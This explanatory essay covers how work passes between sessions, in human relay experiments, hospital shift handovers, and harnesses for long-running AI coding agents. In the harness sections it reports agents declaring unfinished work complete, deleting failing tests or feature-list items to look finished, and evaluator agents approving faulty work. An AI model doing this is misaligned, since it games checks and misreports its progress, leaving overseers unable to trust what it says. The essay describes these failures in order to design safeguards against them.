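An extra minute of reading adds far more to the total time when reading already takes up most of the session. At the top of the table, three more minutes of reading add 45 minutes, while going from seven minutes to eight adds five hours.

Notes also tend to grow. Suppose the first player needs two minutes to read the puzzle, and each player's notes add half a minute of reading for everyone who follows. The first player does seven minutes of useful work, the second six and a half, and the fifteenth none. Together they do 52.5 minutes, so they never finish a puzzle that needs sixty, however many players join. If A is the first player's useful time and g is the reading time that each session adds, the most useful work the relay can do is

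A²/(2g) + A/2.

Doubling sessions from 10 to 20 minutes would raise A from 7 to 17 and the limit from 52.5 minutes to almost 300. This more than fivefold increase in the limit supports Shlegeris's guess that longer turns would be much easier.

Condensing the notes regularly removes the limit. If every fifth player does nothing but shorten them until they again take two minutes to read, each group of five sessions yields 25 minutes of useful work, and the relay finishes the sixty-minute puzzle in its twelfth session. At least one group of players in the 2018 experiment wrote this strategy into its document.

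A clear next step lowers r more directly, because the next player can ignore most of the document. A request for a fast prime test might take a minute to read, however long the notes were. But someone first has to understand the whole puzzle well enough to see that the program needs such a test, and when everyone has ten minutes, nobody may get that far.

*Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving* (Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan, 2018) used a laboratory game to measure the effort of catching up with a predecessor's work. The 168 students worked in chains of four, 42 chains in all, and each student had 25 minutes to discover tools by combining items, for example an axe made from a stick, a sharpened rock and string. Each later student received the previous student's recipes but had to make the tools again before using them. These later students were like an agent that inherits notes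 but not the work product.

Students took 8.2 minutes on average to recreate the tools they inherited. The software recorded the recipes automatically, so h was zero and the useful share was 67%. Students who were second in a chain still ended with about three more tools than those who were first, but the gains became smaller further along. Once they had caught up, students discovered a new tool about every 5.6 minutes, regardless of how many they had inherited. Inheriting tools therefore reduced new discoveries mainly because recreating them took time.

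The measurements also suggest that such a chain would stall once remaking inherited tools left no time for new discoveries. Each additional inherited tool was associated with about 0.18 fewer new ones, as many as students typically discovered in a minute. If each recipe took a minute to carry out, a student who inherited 25 would spend the whole session catching up. A student who also inherited the finished tools would lose almost no time.

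### A chain that learned as fast as one person

Some relays lose very little. In *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks* (Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues, 2021), 80 people played ten unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had two lives per game and then wrote a message to the next player, starting from the one they had received, which they could edit or delete. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and this rose by about 1.5 levels on average with each later position in the chain.

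The researchers compared the chains with people in another experiment who had played the same games alone, with unlimited lives. In most games, a chain reached about the same level as a lone player after about the same number of lives. The comparison is approximate, because the lone players came from a different recruitment site and were paid differently. Even so, splitting the learning among eight strangers seems to have slowed it only slightly.

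One reason is that the experiment gave each player two attempts but no time limit. Reading the message didn't use up an attempt, so r was effectively zero. The median session did get longer, from 47 minutes for the first five positions to 57 for the later ones. The rules of these games are also easy to put into a message, since a player mainly needs to know what to collect, what is deadly and what the space bar does.

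The chains also recovered well from bad players. Sometimes a player failed even the first level, and the next one mastered the whole game. Each player started again from the first level and inherited only the message, so a bad player did no harm as long as the message remained sound. In the relay on Pandigital Step Numbers, by contrast, each player inherited the faulty program itself. Tessler and colleagues also paid a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did. Participants in the programming relay got no such bonus, and Ought found that they needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of just working on the puzzle.

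Passing on a wrong explanation can do harm. Marginal Revolution's *Improving But Not Learning by Doing* (2018) describes an experiment by Derex and colleagues in which chains of five people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person had five trials and passed on the settings and results of the last two. Wheels can get faster this way without anyone understanding why. When people could also pass on their theories, these sometimes held the next person back, possibly by discouraging further experiments. This is a reason to separate a worker's observations, which others can check, from the worker's conclusions in a handover note.

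Receiving work from several predecessors may help. In a jigsaw puzzle experiment, ten chains of people started from puzzles their predecessors had partly completed. The number of pieces solved rose from one generation to the next when people saw three predecessors' puzzles, but not when they saw only one.

A relay also has to do better than having everyone start from scratch and keeping the best result. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tested both arrangements in simulations and with people, and found that the better choice depends on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Independent attempts are useful only when one person can get a usable result in a single session, so they can't replace a relay on a project that takes several months.

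### Preparing the tasks in advance

In the 2018 relay, players had to work out the next self-contained task for themselves. In microtask programming, a designer does this job, describing every function of a program before anyone starts writing it. Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, compared this method with ordinary programming. They asked 28 developers to build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone with their usual tools, starting from an existing program of about 2,000 lines and a list of nine issues. The other half worked on microtasks in two groups of seven.

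Each developer in a group received one function at a time, with its description, current code and tests, and saw nothing else of the program. They had 15 minutes to find one behaviour the function still lacked, write a test for it and implement the behaviour. Another member of the group then reviewed the change.

The groups of seven implemented an average of 29.5 of the 39 behaviours tested, compared with 5.3 for developers working alone. Per hour of a developer's time, the groups produced 1.2 behaviours and the lone developers 1.6, so working in small pieces reduced each person's hourly output by about a quarter. That loss is modest given that group members had only five minutes more per turn than the players in the relay. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced the code rated the two methods' code about equal in quality.

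Part of the advantage came from a faster start. Developers in the groups first submitted work after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 for those working alone, but their first submissions were smaller, at seven lines of code compared with 51. A fairer measure is the time to the first line of code, which was 39 minutes for the groups and 52 for the lone developers.

The experiment's short length also favours microtasks. A lone developer who needs nearly three hours to finish a first issue has little time left in a four-hour session, but would spend those hours only once in a three-month project. The comparison leaves out the designer's work, which the researchers did before the experiment and did not time.

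In *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020), Saito, Iimura and colleagues tried the method on a real project with NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company. A designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing the requirements and preparing descriptions, and six workers then programmed for four weeks. That is one person-week of preparation for every six of programming, although ordinary projects need design work too. To prevent conflicts between tasks, the designer also has to foresee them. One worker was concerned that nobody had specified the order of the tasks, since the way someone built one part could affect another.

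The groups in the controlled experiment also had a way to catch mistakes. Reviewers rejected 89 of the 224 changes they looked at, and only 54% of the code developers submitted remained at the end of the session. This is wasteful, but the 41 players who inherited a faulty line would have benefited from similar review. Nobody in their relay had the job of checking earlier work, and a player who spent a turn looking for errors and found none would have seemed to contribute nothing.

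Neither study covers design or the maintenance of old programs, where the context a worker needs is much harder to confine to one function. The studies therefore support the claim that people can do a great deal of work in short sessions once someone who understands the whole project has divided it up, which is weaker than the factored cognition hypothesis.

### Shift handover in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and researchers can count the errors that follow. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they recorded errors for six months, introduced a structured handover over the next six months, and then recorded errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first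 period.

The structure is called I-PASS, after its five parts:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** why the patient came in, what has happened since and what the plan is.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

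Most handovers already included some version of the first three, but contingency plans and the receiver's summary were less common. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-playing exercises and feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period. Errors in diagnosis fell by more than a third, while medication errors showed no significant change. This pattern fits a better handover, because a diagnosis often depends on what happened during earlier shifts. Doctors spent 2.5 minutes per patient on the spoken handover, compared with 2.4 before.

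The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements could explain part of the result. The nurses who searched the records for errors knew which period the records came from, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. One hospital's error rate fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17% instead of 23%. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction, even though handovers improved at all of them. Starmer and colleagues also introduced all the changes at once, so their results can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the training.

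Later studies have confirmed that I-PASS improves handovers, but have often found no benefit to patients. In 2018 and 2019, six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted it in random order. Their handovers became more complete, but preventable harm was the same before and after, at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The confidence interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, which just excludes the 30% reduction found in the original study. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that handover improvements in orthopaedic surgery lasted for 18 months, with no significant change in readmissions or complications.

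Supporters of I-PASS argue that intensive care staff watch their patients so closely that they would notice most omissions anyway. If so, a structured handover helps most where nobody else is likely to notice an omission. An agent working alone for a day is closer to that situation than a doctor on a well-staffed ward.

Hospitals can keep such a relay going for years because catching up on the previous shift's work takes little of each shift. In the original study, a doctor handed over about 11 patients at a time, which took less than half an hour, or about 4% of a twelve-hour shift. Patients come off the list when they go home, so the reading doesn't keep growing, as it can with a project log.

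### What changes when the workers read fast

In the relays that worked, people could take over with little effort, and a bad turn did little lasting damage. The programming relay often met neither condition. Taking over is much easier for agents. At 400 tokens per page, the ten-page document that used up a player's whole turn would be about 4,000 tokens, or 0.4% of a million-token context window, and a model can process that in seconds.

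For an agent, tokens are a better unit than minutes for T, r and h. Suppose each session needs 600,000 tokens for the day's work and adds ten pages to the notes. The notes would fill the rest of a million-token window after 100 sessions, whereas the ten-minute relay in the example above did its last useful work in session 14. The practical limit would come sooner because models use information less accurately as the window fills, but a sixty-session project might never need its notes tidied.

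Fast reading also changes how much effort a worker should put into writing. A person who spends ten minutes on a good summary may save an hour for those who follow. An agent can instead save the complete record of its session, which takes no writing, and search it in the next session. This moves work from writing (h) to reading (r), where agents are strongest. The agent still has to know what to search for, though, and theahura found no benefit from giving agents their old transcripts in tests on software tasks.

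Current agents could solve most of the 2018 puzzles in one session, so the experiment is more relevant to jobs that take several times longer than an agent's session, just as the puzzles took several times longer than each person's ten minutes. On such a job, an agent would have time to look for an error like the one in the 41-person relay, for instance by running the program on small cases and checking the results another way. But it might not look if the notes describe that part of the program as finished.

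Sessions of the same model have similar skills and write code in a similar style, so they avoid some of the difficulties strangers had in the programming relay. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths studied chains with a total of 1,250 people and found that biases common to human learners limited how far the chains could improve a solution. Tests and outside checks are more likely than another session of the same model to expose a shared error.

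Agents could also copy the last step of I-PASS. Most handover notes go to a reader who cannot question the writer, as in the programming relay. A harness could instead keep the old session open until the new one has read the notes and restated the plan, so that the old session could correct any misunderstanding. The harness would have to start the handover before the old session's context window was full, to leave room for corrections.

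## How an agent is restarted and told where the work stands

In a common design for long programming jobs, the harness starts a new session for each small piece of work and saves what the next session needs in a few files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes how agents fail without this arrangement, even with compaction. Given only a short request to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole site at once. It often ran out of context halfway through a feature, and the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and get the basic site working again. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

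### The restart loop

Anthropic's solution uses two prompts. The first session receives a prompt to set up the files, and every later session receives a prompt to make one step of progress. Prabaker and Wilson's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a talk by two members of Anthropic's staff, sets out what a later session does:

1. Read the progress file and the version history.
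2. Run the setup script and check that the product still works.
3. Choose one item on the feature list that does not yet pass its test.
4. Build it.
5. Test it by operating the product as a user would.
6. If it works, save the change, mark the item as passing and record what happened.
7. End. If any items still fail, the harness starts a new session at step 1.

The check in step 2 comes before any new work because, as a JR Academy tutorial notes, new code can hide an existing fault. Ought's relay had no such check, and 41 programmers inherited the same faulty line.

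In *autonomous coding*, a packaged version of Anthropic's demonstration, each session after the first takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to the documentation. If each session completed one feature, the demonstration's 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours.

### What each file is for

| File | Contents | Who writes and reads it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Every feature the product needs, with steps for testing it and a pass or fail mark | The first session writes it; later sessions choose an item and change only its mark | Attempting everything at once, declaring victory early |
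| Progress file | What each session did and what should come next | Each session reads it at the start and adds to it at the end | Redoing finished work, guessing about unfinished work |
| Version history | Every saved state of the code, with a short description | Each session reads it and adds its own change | Redoing finished work, being unable to undo a bad change |
| Setup script | Commands that start the product | The first session writes it; later sessions run it | Working out again how to start the product, building on a broken one |

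The feature list for the chat website had more than 200 entries. One entry was that the "new chat" button should create a new conversation. It came with five steps for checking this, the last of which was to confirm that the conversation appeared in the sidebar. The first session marked every entry as failing, so even if the website already looked impressive, a later session would see a long list of features that did not work yet.

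An agent that can edit the list can make the work look finished by deleting items that fail. Anthropic's prompt forbids removing or editing tests for this reason, and Osmani describes such deletions as very common. Anthropic's developers also store the list as JSON, a structured data format, because they found that models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

Progress notes can be less formal. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends structured files for test results and free text for notes. Its sample note lists two completed repairs, a failing test to investigate next, and a warning not to remove tests. Prabaker and Wilson suggest recording what the agent tried, what went wrong, what it changed, and whether the change worked. Failed attempts are especially worth recording because the finished product usually doesn't show them.

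The feature list commits later sessions to decisions the first session made with the least information. Wilson says long lists sometimes forced later sessions to carry out mistaken designs. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, a later post, describes a planner that specifies what the product should do but leaves out most technical details. Before each piece of work, the agent that builds it and a separate evaluator agree on what would count as finished.

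The heat pump study would need even more flexibility, with later sessions allowed to add items, such as the interviews for week six, but not to delete them.

The pass marks are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and agents tend to judge their own work generously. In one of Anthropic's trials, an agent working alone built a program for making video games, but the characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to the keyboard. A separate evaluator that tried to play the game could catch such faults, but early versions found real problems, decided they were unimportant and approved the work. The evaluator's grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

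Agents still declare work finished too early. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two weeks in spring 2026 when an agent repeatedly said its work was complete, and each time Meiklejohn opened it and found another part that did not work. A feature list would have helped only if it had included those parts and the agent had tested them properly.

### The Ralph loop

The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a simpler version in July 2025, known as the Ralph Wiggum technique after a character in *The Simpsons*. A short script repeatedly starts a fresh agent with the same prompt. The files change between rounds, so an instruction to do the next unfinished task leads to different work each time.

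In the version Osmani describes, the script takes the next unfinished task from a list, adds any relevant notes and calls the agent. It then runs the tests, adds the result to a progress file and updates the list. Standing rules for the project go in AGENTS.md. The main difference from Anthropic's design is that the script chooses the task and runs the tests, so the agent has less opportunity to declare its work finished. But a script can run only tests that someone has automated, whereas Anthropic's agent can click through a website and judge what it sees.

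Huntley's loop starts each task with an empty context window, but a Claude Code plug-in of the same name keeps one session running with compaction. Whenever the agent tries to stop, the plug-in sends it back to the task, unless the agent has stated that the work is complete or has reached a maximum number of rounds. This may prevent early stopping, but it does not give the agent a fresh context window.

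### Why a restart can help

Each restart takes time and tokens, so it is worth doing only if a fresh session works better than a continued one. It might, and one reason is context rot, the loss of accuracy as the context window fills. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this indirectly in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*. They gave agents the same tasks but varied how much of the earlier work appeared in the prompt. With "full history", the prompt contained every previous action and its result. ACON and PACT compress the history in two different ways, and Semantic Context Handoff (SCH), the researchers' own method, builds a short new prompt at every step.

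| Tasks | Model | Full history | ACON | PACT | SCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | DeepSeek | 68.0% | 80.9% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| 150 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | MiniMax | 64.7% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| 200 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | DeepSeek | 86.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| 417 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | MiniMax | 84.4% | 62.6% | 71.0% | 86.3% |

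With DeepSeek, the full history used about eight times as many tokens per repair as SCH and solved 19 percentage points fewer tasks. Length may not explain the whole difference, because SCH also separates established facts from guesses and finished work from unfinished work. Shortening the history carelessly can hurt performance. On the simulated apps, the full history did almost as well as SCH, and with MiniMax both compression methods did much worse than keeping everything. The first row is an average of three runs, and the other rows are single runs.

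The problem seems to grow with the length of the job. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) tested agents on 75 tasks whose histories could reach about a million tokens. An agent solved 17 tasks with a plain history, and 38 when it could see how much space each part of the history took up and move parts into an archive it could retrieve them from. The advantage was greater on longer histories. Part of it comes from avoiding overflow, since a harness has to cut a plain history once it no longer fits in the context window.

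Models also build on their own earlier errors. If an agent wrongly decides at step 6 that one setting causes a fault, the decision stays in the transcript, and the agent tends to take it for granted in later steps. Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of a system that lets the agent go back to the observations behind such a decision. In the first, the agent could recover only observations connected with its current beliefs and unfinished work. In the second, a failed test or a change of mind also brought back observations from work it had marked as complete. The second version raised the success rate from 80.0% to 86.9% with almost the same number of tokens, and the difference was statistically significant in each of three runs. This suggests that some of the failures came from conclusions the agent could have corrected if it had seen the evidence again.

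A restart removes mistaken conclusions from the context window, but not from the agent's notes. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that spent thirty hours on a simulated island, with a new session every hour and memory files that carried over. One agent had wrongly written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The researchers made a copy of this agent and deleted every mention of the belief from its files, and the copy built significantly taller towers. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and did not get onto one in thirty hours. These individual cases show that written errors can persist, but not how often they do.

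Some models also stop early when they estimate that they are near the end of the context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong tendency to do this. *Prompting best practices* says that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only Claude models that track how much of the window remains, which may explain the behavior. Xu and colleagues argue that models generally cannot work out their remaining space from the text alone, and a model without this information would be less likely to stop early. However, the guide warns that Claude in general might sometimes wrap up its work near the limit. It suggests telling the model that the harness will compact the context and that it should keep going. If this succeeds, it takes much less work than a restart.

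### Reset or compaction

Compaction and resets both free space in the context window. Compaction continues the same session, whereas a reset starts a new one with only the files and a handover note. Anthropic found that compaction did not eliminate context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5 because the agent never got a clean start. A reset provided one, but it took extra tokens and time, and it failed if the note left out something the next session needed.

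Repeated compaction can also gradually lose information, because each new summary partly summarises an older one. If every compaction kept 90% of the details that still mattered, about 35% would remain after ten. A feature list avoids this loss because each session reads the original. A harness that uses compaction can protect the list in the same way by keeping it in a file and showing it to the agent again, as Anthropic's harness regularly does with the product specification.

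Anthropic's own practice changed quickly. Resets were essential in its harness for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 largely stopped rushing near the limit, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's post on Managed Agents says the resets had become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the company also stopped dividing the work into separate features, and the agent completed a coherent two-hour build without being given one feature at a time. (Prabaker's talk dates the change one model later, attributing context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and its disappearance to Opus 4.6.)

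Other parts of harnesses have become unnecessary in the same way. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for newer models, with no measurable loss on its programming tests. Developers who copied the 2025 design may therefore be keeping safeguards against faults their current model no longer has.

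The island study seems to contradict this. Cloos and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than the models for which Anthropic had dropped resets, and found that compaction alone was not enough. After a few hours, the agents became less active and often got stuck in loops, doing nothing. Starting a new session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files.

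The two groups were dealing with different faults. Anthropic's agents, which had a specification to complete and an evaluator that kept sending back problems, had hurried to finish. The island agents had no assigned task and had run out of things to do. Whenever one stopped, the harness sent the same message asking it to continue, and sometimes the agent replied with a single full stop. A transcript full of such exchanges may encourage the model to produce more of them. A summary of that transcript may well describe an agent that has finished, whereas a reset would remove the pattern.

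The length of the runs could also matter. Anthropic's continuous builds lasted roughly two to six hours, while the island agents ran for thirty hours and became idle after a few. An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the same model for thirty hours with and without a long list of unfinished work. Some runs would use hourly resets and others compaction. If only the agents without a list became idle, the lack of a task would be the cause. If agents with a list also slowed down after several hours, continuous sessions would have a limit that Anthropic's shorter builds did not reach.

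Neither group reports how its agents performed with and without resets under otherwise equal conditions. In the island study, the harness also restored the island to its original state every hour, which may have helped as much as the empty context window. Cloos and colleagues expect resets to become unnecessary as agents improve. Wilson advises testing both arrangements on the job in question. *Prompting best practices* still suggests considering a fresh context window instead of compaction, because recent models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

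### Keeping the evidence outside the window

Resets and compaction both require someone to decide what to keep before knowing what the agent will need. Xu and colleagues show how severe this problem can be in the worst case. Suppose a history consists of N unrelated blocks of k bits each, and the agent can keep only B bits, fewer than the total. It then has to reproduce one block, chosen at random. If it has discarded the original history, its chance of success is at most

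B/(Nk) + 1/k.

With 1,000-bit blocks and room for a tenth of the history, that is about 10%, however good the summary is. An agent that keeps the full history in a file can always succeed if its window can hold an index of the blocks plus any one block. Real histories are easier to summarize, because much of their content is repetitive and some parts are clearly more important than others. But the result explains why a better summary cannot fully replace access to the original.

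Several systems therefore keep the complete record outside the context window. Anthropic's Managed Agents stores every event in a log, and the agent can read selected parts of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The blog Irrational Exuberance describes a simpler version, in which the harness compacts the context and then gives the agent the old context as a searchable file. With any saved transcript, the agent still has to know what to search for.

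In Semantic Context Handoff, the model receives a short account of the current state at each step, which includes the task's constraints, established facts, hypotheses, and open, blocked and completed work. Each entry can cite its supporting observations by number. The observations themselves go into an archive, and an ordinary program, rather than another model call, selects which of them to put back into the prompt.

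For example, an agent might inspect a system at step 6, conclude that a setting causes a fault, change the setting and mark the work as complete. The observation from step 6 then leaves the prompt. If a test fails at step 24, the program follows the link from the completed work and puts the observation back, so the agent can reconsider its diagnosis without knowing what to search for. In the tests with DeepSeek, the observations restored this way were 18 steps old on average, and two thirds were more than ten steps old. Keeping only the most recent part of the history would have missed most of them.

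SCH in effect performs a handover at every step, and its agents still solved more tasks than agents with the full history. Frequent handovers are therefore not harmful if the notes are well organised and lead back to the evidence. On the main set of software repairs, SCH's lead over PACT was not statistically significant, although SCH used 43% fewer tokens. Each test covered a single task of limited length, so the results do not show how well such an archive works after weeks of use.

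*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a succession of agents. In its system, Engram, each agent tries to improve an algorithm by forming a hypothesis, writing code, running a simulation and analysing the result. When it finishes, it stores all its code and results in an archive, then summarises in a shared research digest what it learned, what did not work and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the digest and looks things up in the archive as needed.

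One test problem was to copy large amounts of data between cloud data centres as cheaply as possible within a time limit. The researchers ran Engram with OpenAI's o3 model and removed parts of Engram to see what each contributed.

| Arrangement | What carries over | Average cost of the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no compaction | No handover | $902 |
| One agent with compaction | A summary of its earlier context | $765 |
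| Succession of agents, code only | The best code so far | $700 |
| Succession of agents, full Engram | Code, digest and archive | $662 |

The best solution designed by people cost $626. With compaction, the agent's solution cost $139 more. Resets that passed on only the work product reduced the gap to $74, and adding the notes and archive reduced it to $36. Removing either the digest or the archive made the results slightly worse, and removing the digest had the larger effect.

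One run suggests why agents need notes as well as code. The best solution so far cost $772, and an agent tried to replace it with a more mathematical method, which raised the cost to $1,104. The next attempt also failed. A later agent read about these failures, kept the general mathematical approach but simplified the calculation, and reduced the cost to $644. If the harness had given later agents only the best code, they would have received the $772 solution and no record of the more promising method.

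This result comes from one problem with an exact score, and o3 is a 2025 model that has since fallen far behind newer ones. The agent working alone also ran fewer useful experiments than the others, which partly explains its poor result. A newer model might do better in a single long session, as Anthropic's did, but it would still benefit from a record of failed approaches if the job outlasted that session.

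## What is lost when one agent takes over from another

Engram's agents did better with notes and an archive than with the best code alone, but that result came from one optimisation problem. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) made a similar comparison on 75 software repairs. They interrupted an agent partway through each repair and gave its unfinished work to a successor.

### Taking over a half-finished repair

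The repairs came from SWE-bench Verified, and each would take an engineer between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen model started each one. KC and Budathoki saved the state of the code at up to three points in each run: after the agent first changed the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change once a test had failed. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 points in total.

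At each point, a successor received the original request and the files as they stood. It had either no further context, the full record of the first agent's actions and their results, a free-form summary, or structured notes. The structured notes had fixed headings, such as the latest test result, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action. With three successors, this made 2,172 runs. In the table below, an event is one action by the model or one result returned to it.

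| Successor | Context | Median events | Prompt tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Qwen | Full record | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Qwen | Summary | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Files only | 49 | 0.74 million | 42.5% |
| Gemma | Full record | 21 | 0.30 million | 49.2% |
| Gemma | Summary | 33 | 0.32 million | 44.2% |
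| Gemma | Structured notes | 39 | 0.32 million | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Files only | 175 | 3.94 million | 34.3% |
| Devstral | Full record | 73 | 1.66 million | 49.2% |
| Devstral | Summary | 123 | 2.30 million | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 125 | 2.30 million | 44.8% |

Context of any kind cut the median number of events by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. Solved rates rose by between 1 and 15 percentage points, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from notes could be due to chance. A successor with only the files could therefore often still finish the repair, but it had to repeat much of the investigation. The full record made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did. It still used far fewer tokens overall than the files alone, because the successor had less to explore. (These figures leave out the cost of writing the notes.)

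The solved rates combine two jobs, finishing a repair and keeping a finished one intact. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already passed the official tests, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Devstral broke 14 of these 61 repairs when given only the files, and one when it also had a summary. Overall, Devstral solved 17 more repairs with a summary than without, and 13 of those were repairs the first agent had already finished. A diligent newcomer who puts the trade association's figures back into the heat pump spreadsheet makes the same kind of mistake.

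### Why failed attempts are hard to inherit

Context made the most difference after a failed test. In those 31 cases, the full record raised Qwen's solved rate from 35.5% to 48.4% and Devstral's from 19.4% to 38.7%. After the first change to the program, it raised them by only 1.3 and 10.7 percentage points. Successors given only the files also had the most work to do after a failed test, with a median of 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral.

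Early on, the files contain most of what the first agent has produced, and a successor can read the change in them. After a failure, the successor needs to know which test failed, how it failed, and how the latest change was meant to help. The files contain none of this, so the successor can't tell whether an altered line was the original idea or an attempt to fix it. The differences are small, though, with Qwen gaining four repairs and Gemma solving two fewer with a summary than with the files alone.

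Notes failed in two main ways. Some summarized the work but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Others contained a mistaken interpretation that the successor accepted without checking the code. No format was best in every case. In one repair, only the full record led to a solution. In another, only the structured notes did, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the fix.

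All three models are small open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably work out more from the files, so the percentages may not apply to the best current agents. KC and Budathoki also did not compare the successor agents with an uninterrupted agent, so their results show how much context helps after a handover but not the total loss a handover causes.

### When the full record is not enough

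*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the 1,039 tasks of HSC-Bench. In 300 of them, the model had to find the code relevant to a software issue. In the other 739, it had to continue an unfinished conversation, customer order or progress report on programming work. Each of these 739 tasks has 8 to 17 requirements, such as keeping to a plan the user has chosen or not repeating a completed operation, and a model passes a task in full only if it meets all of them.

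| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Required end state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Li and colleagues gave the first three about the same length. The recent transcript, which is the last part of the history word for word, did slightly better than a summary of the whole history, partly because the researchers had to cut some summaries short. Structured state, which lists the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work, still scored three points higher on requirements met than the summaries that had not been cut.

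GPT-5.4 failed 42% of the tasks even when it had the full history and no information was missing. When the researchers supplied the required end state, meaning the values the model was supposed to arrive at, it failed only 15%. About two thirds of the failures with a full history disappeared once the model no longer had to work out the current state of the task, while replacing the narrative summary with the full history removed only about a quarter of the failures. On these tasks, GPT-5.4's difficulty using the information was a bigger problem than the loss of information.

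The last row is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic target, because it gives away part of the answer. The tasks are also synthetic. Li and colleagues kept the 739 of 1,130 candidates that passed their checks, including one that the task could not be solved without the history. Ordinary handovers may therefore be easier.

A model can misuse information it has. In one task, an agent had changed the delivery address on an order, and only the final report remained. The structured state recorded the change. Given the structured state, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and submitted the report, but Qwen 3.5 Plus changed the address again and stopped without reporting. Qwen submitted the report when it had the recent transcript instead.

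Such repetition was rare. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which the structured state explicitly recorded a completed address change. The six models repeated the change in two of 114 runs, both on this task. Entering the same address twice does no harm, unlike paying a supplier twice. An order system that rejects duplicate requests would prevent such repeats even if the model misread its notes.

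### How losses add up over many handovers

Li and colleagues point out that if a model wrongly reports an operation as complete, a later model could skip work that still needs doing. A test with a single handover ends too early to show this. It might count the false report as one unmet requirement, when in a real project the report could mislead every later session.

Small losses at each handover also compound. Suppose each agent writes a new note using only the previous note and its own work, and a particular fact has probability p of surviving each handover. It then survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. In the heat pump study, an agent might note on day 15 why it rejected the association's figures, and that reason might become important on day 40, after 25 handovers.

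| Chance of surviving one handover | After 25 handovers | After 59 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 78% | 55% |
| 97% | 47% | 17% |
| 95% | 28% | 5% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.2% |

For a fact to have a 90% chance of surviving all 59 handovers, p would have to be 99.8%. A test of one handover with a hundred facts could hardly distinguish 99.8% from 99%, although the results after 59 handovers would be very different.

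If the agent can look the reason up at its source, the number of handovers in between no longer matters. Suppose the session on day 15 has a 95% chance of entering the reason in a decision log that later sessions never rewrite, and the session on day 40 has a 90% chance of finding it there. The overall chance is about 86%, compared with 28% if the reason passes from note to note with a 95% chance of surviving each handover.

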